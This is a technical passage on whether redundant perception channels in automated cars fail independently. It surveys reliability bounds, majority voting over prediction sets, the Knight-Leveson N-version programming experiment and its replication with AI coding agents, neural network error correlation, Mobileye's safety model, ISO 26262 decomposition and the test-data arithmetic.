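Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for problems common to both channels, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

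C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average values when no such problem exists. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, it is about 0.00002. Reducing both P_A and P_B to 0.0001 only brings it down to about 0.00001, because C remains. Littlewood and Rushby took their value for C from a limit recommended for common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems.

There is usually little evidence for choosing C. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) avoids this choice by using only separate beliefs about each channel. If an assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that p_B is below 0.0001, the probability that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 15%. The assessor can therefore be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001,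 regardless of how the two beliefs depend on each other.

The remaining doubt can still dominate the average risk. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% sure that p_B is below 0.01. The bound on the average failure probability is about 0.05, because both claims might be wrong together, in which case A might always fail and B might be certain to be imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is no more than 0.001, the paper's second theorem lowers the bound to about 0.00005.

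Few perception channels could support a claim of perfection. A learned detector is far too complex. A short program that stops the car whenever the lidar registers something in its path is a better candidate, since engineers could formally verify it. But the whole channel has to be perfect, including the sensor. If a dark, wet surface reflects too little light, the lidar fails on that input, and the same surface may be hard to detect with the camera. Whether B fails then depends on the input again, so the product helps only if engineers can rule out such inputs. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure, citing a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that they attribute to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

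Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If a quasi-perfect B can still fail with a tiny probability q, the same reasoning gives a bound of p_A × p_B + q, where p_B is now the probability that B is worse than quasi-perfect. This suits sensors better, but someone still has to show that q is tiny.

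### Majority voting over prediction sets

Another approach is to work out what a vote can guarantee however the channels' errors depend on each other. It starts with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns each channel's estimate into an interval with a known hit rate. For example, an engineer measures the camera's error on 9,999 labelled inputs and takes the 9,990th smallest as the half-width of its interval. On a new input from the same source, this interval contains the true distance with probability at least 99.9%. It therefore misses with probability at most α = 0.001, and α takes the place of p.

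*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) combines K such sets by keeping every value that lies in more than half of them. If each set misses the truth with probability at most α, the combined set contains it with probability at least 1 − 2α, whatever the dependence between the sets. This is because at most Kα sets miss per input on average, and the combined set misses only when at least K/2 of them do. If that happened on more than a fraction 2α of inputs, the average would exceed Kα.

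For an odd K, the vote goes wrong only if at least (K + 1)/2 sets miss, so the bound improves to 2αK/(K + 1), which is 1.5α for three channels. The same bound holds for Marzullo's method with n = 3 and f = 1, because its output contains every value that lies in at least two of the three intervals. If all three intervals have the same half-width, the probability that the median is off by more than that half-width is also at most 1.5α.

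Voting makes the guarantee slightly worse than that of a single channel, which misses with probability α. The worst case can occur, for example, when each pair of channels (camera and lidar, camera and radar, lidar and radar) misses together on a separate 0.05% of inputs. Each channel then misses on 0.1% of inputs, but the vote is wrong on 0.15%.

The same counting works for other thresholds. If the combined set keeps the values that lie in at least n − f of n sets, it misses with probability at most nα/(f + 1). For three channels with α = 0.001:

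| Values to keep | Bound for any dependence | Probability if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one interval | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| In at least two | 0.0015 | 0.000003 |
| In all three | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For the independent case, the table assumes that each interval misses with probability exactly 0.001. The first row gives the best guarantee but the widest set, which can contain values far from the truth if the channels disagree. The last row gives the narrowest set and the worst guarantee. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the 1 − Kα guarantee for values common to all K sets becomes useless when K is large. With two channels, "more than half" means both, so the vote has a miss probability of up to 2α.

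The middle row shows how much the dependence assumption matters. If misses were independent, the vote would miss 1/500 as often as the dependence-free bound allows. If the three intervals were always identical, the vote would miss as often as one channel. Gasparin and Ramdas expect independent sets to do better than 1 − α in practice, but the guarantee does not cover this unless someone shows that the misses are independent or nearly so.

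### What average coverage leaves open for one decision

The 99.85% coverage for the three-channel vote is an average over all the inputs the car might meet, so it doesn't measure how reliable the vote is in fog. It is also an average over the labelled data the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky sample can give a car a higher miss rate than the guarantee suggests.

If a condition makes up a share w of all inputs, the miss rate within it can be as high as the overall rate divided by w. If fog makes up 1% of inputs, a vote with an overall miss rate of 0.15% could miss on 15% of foggy inputs and never miss elsewhere. In a condition that makes up 0.15% of inputs or less, the vote could miss every time and still meet the guarantee.

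The probability of error given agreement is also an average over operating conditions. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, both channels are faulty on about 0.0011% of inputs. If fog makes up 1% of inputs and all these joint faults occur in it, they affect about 0.11% of foggy inputs, which is 100 times the average. Calibrating each channel separately for fog, night or different distances gives a guarantee for each condition, but this requires enough labelled data from each, and each guarantee is still an average within its condition.

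A car also makes 20 decisions during a 10-second approach, so the probability that the vote misses on at least one of them can be up to 20 × 0.15%, or 3%. This is still an average over approaches. If a certain kind of obstacle causes a shared error that lasts for the whole approach, all 20 decisions may be wrong.

The braking rule depends on the small share of inputs with a true distance of 18 m or less. If these inputs account for one decision in 1,000, a vote could be wrong on all of them and still meet its 99.85% guarantee.

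## Do redundant perception channels fail together in practice?

How much a second channel helps depends mainly on how often it is faulty on the same inputs as the first. Nobody can determine that from a design, so it has to be measured. The best-known measurement, from 1986, was of computer programs, not sensors.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the machine runs them all and compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, list systems that already used this method. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a preset delay if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around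 Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs' results differed. Both are consistency tests with a safe response to FAIL, but neither detects an error if both programs produce the same wrong output.

To find out how often programs fail together, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write one program each, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and output 240 intermediate true-or-false results. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

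Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst on just under 1%.

Two or more of the 27 versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the number expected if they had failed independently (about 126, inferred from the study's test statistic). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

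In some pairs, one version failed on every input where the other failed. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, all of which were among the 936 where an Irvine version failed. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average. Their joint failure rate equaled the failure rate of the better version, which is the highest value possible (the Fréchet bound), although the two programmers studied at opposite ends of the United States.

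The researchers found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

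But the same mistake does not always cause failures on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs.

### The dispute about the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students later criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults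 removed from those programs before acceptance, only two were identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA figures count faults in program text, while independence depends on which inputs make the programs fail. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had seen in their own programs. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also doubted that the UCLA programs were very diverse, because the 64-page specification for those programs prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail.

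A later experiment supports Knight and Leveson on this point. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA ran 20 programs, written at four universities, on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

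Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the versions fail in a similar way, so counting every joint failure overstates the danger. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. Their reply is a good one for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but Joseph's objection matters more for agreement checks than it did in the original debate, because only matching errors endanger a car that can stop when its channels disagree.

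Most of the errors appear to have matched. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome as before. Each result is either true or false, so two versions that get the same result wrong must give the same answer.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment, where voting among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, so a designer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40.

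### Hard inputs make separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that programs written by people who never speak to each other can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs is the ordinary failure probability p.

Now fix an input x and have two people write the program separately. Nothing connects their work, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

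P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts, even though the programmers worked in complete isolation. Comparing this with the earlier formula for the joint probability gives the correlation ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

The same reasoning applies to perception if θ(x) is the probability that a newly trained detector is faulty on input x. Suppose θ is 0.1 on the 1% of inputs that are hard and zero on all others. Then each detector is faulty with probability p = 0.001, but two are both faulty with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. This is 100 times p² and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Keeping the two development teams apart does not reduce this correlation, because the same inputs are hard for both detectors.

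The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that people might write, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. In the 1986 experiment, some pairs of failing versions had no failures in common, while in others the worse version failed every time the better one did.

### When deliberate diversity helps

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure probability becomes

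P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. This is the theoretical argument for pairing a camera with a lidar instead of with a second camera.

Suppose the camera is faulty only when there is a low sun ahead, and the lidar only when there is a wet black obstacle. Each condition occurs in 1% of all inputs, and the channel it affects is faulty on a tenth of those. If the two conditions never coincide, the channels are never faulty together, and the covariance is −0.000001, which exactly cancels p_A p_B.

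Negative covariance can at best lower the probability that both channels fail from the 0.000001 expected under independence to zero, while positive covariance can raise it to almost 0.001 if both tend to fail on the same inputs. For reliable channels, the designer's main task is therefore to avoid positive covariance.

This is difficult even for sensors that work in very different ways. Fog hinders a camera far more than a radar, while radar software may ignore stationary cars because it has trouble telling them from bridges and signs. Suppose again that each channel is faulty on a tenth of its hard inputs, and that fog and stationary cars each appear in 1% of all inputs. If stationary cars are as common in fog as they are overall, the covariance is zero. But fog causes pile-ups, and if stationary cars are five times as common in fog as they are overall, joint faults become five times as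 common as independence predicts, even though the sensors share no physical weakness.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original missile specification to five coding agents running various language models, and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

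Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, and nearly all the joint failures came from one set of about that many inputs. Voting cannot help on these inputs if most of the group makes the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model.

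### How neural networks share errors

Learned detectors might share fewer errors than programmers do, since engineers can vary the training in many ways and even train networks to differ. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this in 2021 with small image classifiers. Their results are early evidence about learned perception and come from tasks much simpler than driving.

They trained pairs of networks on two datasets. EMNIST contains images of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photos of animals and machines in ten classes. Within each pair, the networks had the same or separate training data, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of setting their initial weights. The researchers then measured the correlation between the two networks being wrong:

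| Training data | Architecture and initial weights | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Separate | Same | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Separate | Different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only training on separate data made a clear difference to how often the networks failed together. Even the most diverse letter classifiers, each wrong on about 10% of images, often shared errors: when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time. The separate data were two halves of a single dataset, so both networks still learned from images collected and labelled in the same way.

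These figures include every image that both networks got wrong, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. An agreement test would catch a letter that one network misreads as *g* and the other as *y*, so its risk is lower than the correlations suggest, though the experiment does not show how much lower.

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether hard images explained the correlation. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If this uncertainty captured all the differences in difficulty, the correlation within each group should have been close to zero, but it stayed well above zero in every group. Among the images on which the networks were most certain, the correlation was between 0.99 and 1, so whenever one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too.

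Wrong labels might explain part of this result. If a clear *n* is labelled *h*, two good networks will both output *n* with high confidence, and the test will count both as wrong. But the result is a warning for designers who plan to trust agreement more when both channels report high confidence.

### Training networks to make different errors

The researchers next changed the training so that whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the other was penalized for assigning a high probability to that same answer. For two networks that classified letters, increasing the weight of this penalty lowered the correlation from about 0.7 to below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and making the pair's combined answer nearly one percentage point more accurate.

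With five networks, a lower correlation did not always mean fewer joint errors:

| Weight of the penalty | Average correlation | Images on which all five were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 7% |

With the heaviest penalty, some networks became so inaccurate that all five were wrong together more often than before, despite the lower correlation. A safety argument therefore has to limit P(both faulty) itself, because two bad channels can still fail together too often even when ρ is small.

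Giving each network a different view of an object helped more than any change to the training. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and gave each network a flat image from one angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. Without any penalty, the average correlation fell to about 0.24.

The five networks' errors were still correlated. Each network was right on 70% to 82% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of digits, but they were all wrong on about 3%. One plausible reason is that a badly written digit is hard to read from any angle. Adding the penalty brought no further benefit here.

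### Object detectors in a driving simulator

Object detectors are closer to what a car uses, because they find objects as well as name them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares seven detectors on images from the driving simulator CARLA, which supplies the true position of every object. It evaluates all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three on the same camera images.

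For each image, they list every real object and every false detection made by any detector in the group. They then calculate what share of this list all the detectors got wrong, either by missing the same object or by reporting the same false one. Their measure of coverage is one minus the average share, so the shares below follow from their figures:

| Detectors | Share that all of them got wrong |
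|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| Best pair (FCOS and SSD) | 7.1% |
| Worst pair (SSD and YOLOv5n) | 15.8% |
| Best group of three (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD) | 5.4% |
| Worst group of three (YOLOv8n, SSD and YOLOv5n) | 13.7% |

Detectors with different architectures generally shared fewer errors. Three detectors from the YOLO family had a shared error of 13.1%, only slightly lower than the 14.5% for two of them. Five detectors with different architectures still had a shared error of 4.4%.

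These shares do not directly test independence, because the study does not compare them with what independent detectors would produce. The counting method also makes that comparison difficult, because one detector's false detections can lower the shared part even when all the detectors miss the same objects. If two detectors miss the same ten of 100 real objects, the shared part is 10%. If a third detector misses the same ten and adds 50 false detections of its own, the list grows to 150 entries and the shared part falls to 6.7%.

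Their figures do allow a rough check for independence. For two detectors, the individual error rates add up to the share that both got wrong plus the share that at least one got wrong. For FCOS and SSD, this is 7.1% + 32.2% = 39.3%. If the errors were independent, the share that both got wrong would be the product of the individual error rates. Given their sum, that product is largest when the two rates are equal, so it could be at most 19.65% squared, or 3.9%. The actual share, 7.1%, is 1.8 times that maximum.

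The same calculation for the other pairs gives ratios of up to 4.1, with the highest for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. In all 21 pairs, the detectors were wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The check is rough because the list leaves out all the places where there was no object and no detector reported one.

Nagao and Machida also ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras mounted up to 0.6 m to either side of the centre. The shared part was 9.7%, about the same as for YOLOv8n and RT-DETR on a single image. This probably understates the benefit of the extra cameras, because the study scored every camera on the objects visible from the central one.

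For the braking car, a detection also has to put the obstacle at the right distance. The study counts a detection as correct if its box in the image overlaps the true box enough, so a channel could meet that criterion and still get the distance wrong by 3 m.

### What a camera, a lidar and a radar have in common

These networks all processed either the same camera images, nearby views, or projections of the same digit. A camera, a lidar and a radar differ much more, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their findings do not directly apply to these sensors. The simulator and toy experiments cannot show how often two of these channels are faulty together, or how often their estimates then still agree within δ. Measuring both directly would require running all three channels on labelled drives on real roads, including in snow, fog and heavy rain.

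An engineer can still list what the channels share. The examples in this table are possible mechanisms, without any claim about how common they are:

| Shared cause | How it could affect several channels | Would an agreement test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Annotators mark objects in lidar scans and copy the marks to the camera images, so both detectors learn to ignore what the lidar barely registers | No, if both miss the object |
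| Calibration | Engineers align the camera with a lidar whose own position on the car they entered wrongly by 0.5 m | No, both distances are off by 0.5 m |
| Clocks | All readings are older than their timestamps indicate | No, if the delay is the same for all |
| Maps | Both channels discard objects outside the mapped road, and the map lacks a new lane | No, both report nothing |
| Weather | Fog lowers the contrast of the camera image and scatters the lidar's light | Only if the channels err differently |
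| Unusual objects | An overturned truck resembles nothing in either training set | Only if one channel still reports it |

The first four causes lie in data and software that the designer supplies to more than one channel, so adding another kind of sensor does not remove them. For example, if all timestamps are wrong by a quarter of a second, a car driving at 12 m/s has a 3 m error in every channel, and the camera, lidar and radar all report an obstacle 17.1 m away as about 20.1 m away. This shared error led to the crash in the first braking-car example.

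Engineers can look for such causes in the design and remove some of them, for instance by labelling the camera images without using the lidar scans. The experiments with separate training data suggest that this could help. Weather and unusual objects are harder to handle because they are part of the car's surroundings. For these, engineers can only choose sensors with different weaknesses and test how often those weaknesses coincide.

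Shared labels can also distort the measured rate of joint faults. If the annotators overlook an object and both detectors miss it, a test based on those labels counts both detectors as correct. The measured rate is then too low, and an agreement test would not catch the uncounted cases either.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

A deployed system can also follow two wrong sensors and reject a correct one. This reportedly happened in November 2014 on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

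According to accounts of the incident, two of the sensors froze at similar values during the climb. The flight computers used these two and rejected the third, which still worked. The frozen values later triggered the automatic stall protection, which pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not about to stall. The aircraft lost height before the pilots regained control.

A vote among three sensors is safe only if at most one is faulty. Here two were faulty and outvoted the correct one, as the camera and lidar outvoted the radar in the earlier fusion example with f = 1.

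When two sensors freeze at about the same moment, all three readings still agree and are initially correct. The error grows only as the true angle changes. A monitor could therefore also check whether each reading changes when the aircraft pitches up or down, and flag the two that don't as suspect. This check would not help during steady flight, because a working sensor's reading hardly changes then either.

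## Can sufficient independence be shown before deployment?

Before selling a car, a developer needs to know how often its camera and lidar will be faulty at the same time. If their faults were independent, the necessary test driving would fall from an impossible amount to a manageable one.

### How much testing independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much labelled data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They start from the 2019 German rate of about one traffic death per 250 million km. In their most favourable case, the automated car has to be ten times safer, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. Perception may then cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion km, so the tolerable probability per kilometre, p_tol, is 0.0000000002.

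Suppose a car drives N kilometres without a fatal accident. If its true accident probability were p_tol, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p_tol) to the power of N. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p_tol ≈ 3 / p_tol = 15 billion km

With one labelled frame for every 10 m, this comes to 1.5 trillion frames. If each frame takes five minutes to label at the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Under less favourable assumptions, the number of frames rises to 23,000 trillion.

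Now let two subsystems each detect other road users without help from the other, so that perception fails only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the system fails with probability p_sub², and each subsystem only has to satisfy

p_sub ≤ √p_tol ≈ 0.000014

That is one failure in about 71,000 km. To be 95% sure of both subsystems, the developer tests each at 97.5% confidence, which raises the factor from 3 to −ln(0.025), or about 3.7. Each subsystem then needs about 261,000 km without a failure. Together they need 522,000 km, or 52.2 million frames, a reduction by a factor of about 28,700. At the same price per frame, the labels would cost about 40 million euros.

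With three independent subsystems, the formula gives about 2.1 million frames. (Gottschalk and colleagues print 1.54 million, which leaves out the stricter confidence level for each subsystem.)

The reduction in required test data also depends on the unit used to count failures. The calculation counts failures per kilometre, so it treats two subsystems as failing together if both fail within the same kilometre, even 500 m apart. If failures are counted per frame and frames are treated as independent, the same formula requires only 5.2 million frames. That figure is too low because real failures usually last longer than one frame.

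### What a small correlation costs

If the failures have a correlation ρ, the condition on each subsystem becomes p_sub² + ρ p_sub(1 − p_sub) ≤ p_tol. Gottschalk and colleagues work out the case of ρ = 0.01, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

| Correlation ρ | Each subsystem may fail once in | Frames to test both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 km | 52 million |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 km | 74 million |
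| 0.001 | 5 million km | 3.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 50 million km | 37 billion |
| 0.6 | 3 billion km | 2.2 trillion |

Nearly all of the saving disappears unless ρ is about as small as p_sub. The last row is close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers. In that case, testing two subsystems takes more data than testing the whole system directly, because the developer needs two test sets and a higher confidence level for each.

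If a third subsystem's failures have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two, adding it reduces the number of frames required by a factor of only about 1,000 in total, compared with 100 for two subsystems. That still leaves about 1.5 billion frames before correcting for separate test sets and confidence levels.

### Proving low correlation takes as much data as the original test

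A developer who wants the saving in the first row has to show that ρ is no larger than about 0.000014. Gottschalk and colleagues ask how much data this takes in the best case, when the true correlation is zero. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the developer needs

N ≈ z² / p_sub² = z² / p_tol

where z is about 1.96 for a two-sided 95% confidence interval. This gives 19 billion km. The paper uses a smaller value of z², which gives 14 billion km. Either way, the developer is back at roughly the 15 billion km that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

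A simple count gives the same result for any degree of dependence. Let q be the probability that the second subsystem fails when the first one does, so the system fails with probability p_sub × q. To show with 95% confidence that q is below some limit, the developer must observe about 3/q failures of the first subsystem with no joint failure. Collecting these failures takes about 3/(p_sub × q) km. Since p_sub × q must not exceed p_tol, the distance is at least 3/p_tol, again 15 billion km. More reliable subsystems do not shorten the test, because their failures take longer to collect.

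Refuting independence is much easier than showing it. If the second subsystem fails in 60% of the cases where the first one fails, a handful of failures will reveal the dependence.

To confirm independence with less data, the developer has to make another assumption, for example that joint failures occur only in conditions engineers already know about, such as fog. If fog makes up 1% of driving, a test confined to fog needs 1% of the distance, or 150 million km. But only the original test could show that there are no joint failures outside fog.

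One could also measure how often moderate errors coincide, since these are common enough to count, and extrapolate to dangerous ones. The extrapolation fails if the dangerous errors have different causes. A camera and a lidar might have unrelated 0.3 m errors from noise but share a 3 m error caused by a wrong timestamp.

### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance chips and software, has relied on this kind of saving since 2017. That year, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances and giving way. It also addresses how a developer could validate the sensing these rules depend on.

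It does not assume full independence. Two kinds of failure are *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

With c = 1, the failures coincide no more often than independent ones would. If three subsystems vote and each fails with probability at most p, the vote is wrong only if at least two fail. There are three pairs, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most 3cp². For a target of one in a billion and c = 1, each subsystem can have a failure probability of up to about 0.000018. The developer can show this with roughly 100,000 examples per subsystem instead of a billion for the whole system.

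The condition is fairly forgiving if c is a fixed number. Since the bound grows with cp², a c of 100 makes the tests only ten times as long. But a fixed c is a strong assumption for rare failures. Using the correlation formula for two subsystems with the same p,

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

For p = 0.000018, a correlation of 0.01 gives a c of about 550. Keeping c at 2 or below requires a correlation of at most 0.000018.

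The value of c can also increase as the subsystems improve. Suppose engineers halve each subsystem's failure rate by removing only failures that the subsystems do not share. P(both fail) stays the same while p² falls to a quarter, so c quadruples. An estimate of c from early prototypes, which fail often enough to measure it, may therefore be far too low for the finished product.

The paper defends the condition on physical grounds. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to harmless metal objects, which do not affect a camera. In fog and heavy rain, a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar may detect objects that are not there. The paper counts missed objects and false objects separately, so bad weather need not cause the same kind of failure in both sensors.

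This is a good reason to prefer different kinds of sensor to three cameras, but it does not give a value for c. Both sensors can also miss the same dark, wet obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues do not discuss Mobileye, but their result applies directly to its condition, so showing from driving data alone that c is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a car ahead, but three subsystems may give three different answers about where a lane runs. Mobileye later proposed a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which the primary subsystem produces an answer and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer instead.

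A wrong answer gets through in three ways:

- The primary is wrong, and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian correctly rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each of these requires at least two of the three subsystems to fail, so the bound is again 3cp². The design extends voting to answers that can't be counted directly, but it relies on the same condition. A guardian trained on the same labels as the primary may accept exactly the answers it should reject.

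### What ISO 26262 requires before a requirement may be divided

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a procedure for dividing a safety requirement between redundant elements. The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The procedure, called *ASIL decomposition*, lets a developer replace one D requirement with two redundant B requirements, or with one C and one A. The developer can also keep one element at D and let the other follow ordinary quality management.

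Decomposition is allowed on two main conditions. Each of the two elements must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. Independence here means that no dependent failure can lead to a violation of the requirement. The standard distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure:

- In a *cascading failure*, a failure of one element makes another fail. For example, a short circuit in the camera could cut the power to the lidar.
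- In a *common-cause failure*, a single event makes both fail. For example, one overheated computer could corrupt both detectors.

To show independence, engineers carry out a *dependent-failure analysis*. They examine what the elements share, such as power supplies, clocks, input data, software libraries, suppliers and exposure to heat or vibration. They then remove or control each plausible cause of a dependent failure. Running the same software twice does not count as independence, because a bug would affect both copies.

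The result is an argument that the engineers have dealt with every plausible cause they found, not a probability that both elements fail together. The levels describe how rigorously a company must develop an element, so splitting D into two Bs does not multiply two failure probabilities. Decomposition also leaves the standard's numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged.

For the braking car, this analysis can find several shared causes that an agreement test misses, including a clock, calibration, or map that both channels use. The comparator that checks the two distances also belongs in the analysis, because a bug there could pass a wrong distance even when one channel is right.

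The analysis does not cover the case where both detectors work as designed and still fail to recognize an overturned truck, because ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions and neither detector has malfunctioned. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, point out that the standard does not cover such shortcomings of perception. Its methods are also hard to transfer to perception, they write, because nobody can fully specify what perception should do in every situation, vehicle variant and environment. They were writing about the 2011 edition, but the second edition, from 2018, also leaves out how well a system performs when it has no fault.

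A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Developers following it look for conditions that trigger such failures and evaluate the remaining risk. They could treat shared blind spots as one of these conditions, but they would still need evidence from tests, in the volumes given above.

### Could a fleet collect enough data?

Berk and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi worked out how reliable each sensor would have to be. In their example, perception may have one critical failure in a billion hours. Showing this directly would take about 2 billion hours of driving without a failure. Cars already on the road drive far more than any test fleet.

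They then let three sensors vote on whether an object exists, with two votes needed to confirm it, so the result is wrong if two sensors report a false object or miss a real one. They count errors in half-second steps, because a car ignores an error that disappears after one or two measurements. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor is allowed about 0.0015 critical errors per hour, and about 1,000 hours of driving is enough to show that a sensor meets this limit. With one-hour steps, the limit would be one error in 55,000 hours.

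To include dependence, they use the *beta-binomial model*. At each step, the model draws one error probability for all sensors, and each sensor then errs independently with that probability. This is the earlier idea that some inputs are harder than others, with difficulty following a beta distribution and the correlation ρ setting how much it varies.

For ρ = 0.01, this model allows each sensor only about one error in 30 million hours. Showing that a sensor meets this limit would take nearly 60 million hours without an error. That is far more than a test programme could drive, but 100,000 customer cars each driving an hour a day would reach that total in about 19 months.

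Berk and colleagues are more hopeful than Gottschalk and colleagues, arguing that sensors with different physical principles should be only weakly dependent and that weak dependence would still greatly reduce testing. Both groups are right about the arithmetic. The reduction from 2 billion to 60 million hours is large, but it only helps someone who has the fleet and knows ρ. Berk and colleagues themselves list the dependence between radar, camera and lidar errors as a subject for further research.

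The beta-binomial model also has a single ρ for all pairs of sensors, so it cannot represent a camera and a lidar that share most of their errors while the radar shares none. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some extreme forms of dependence.

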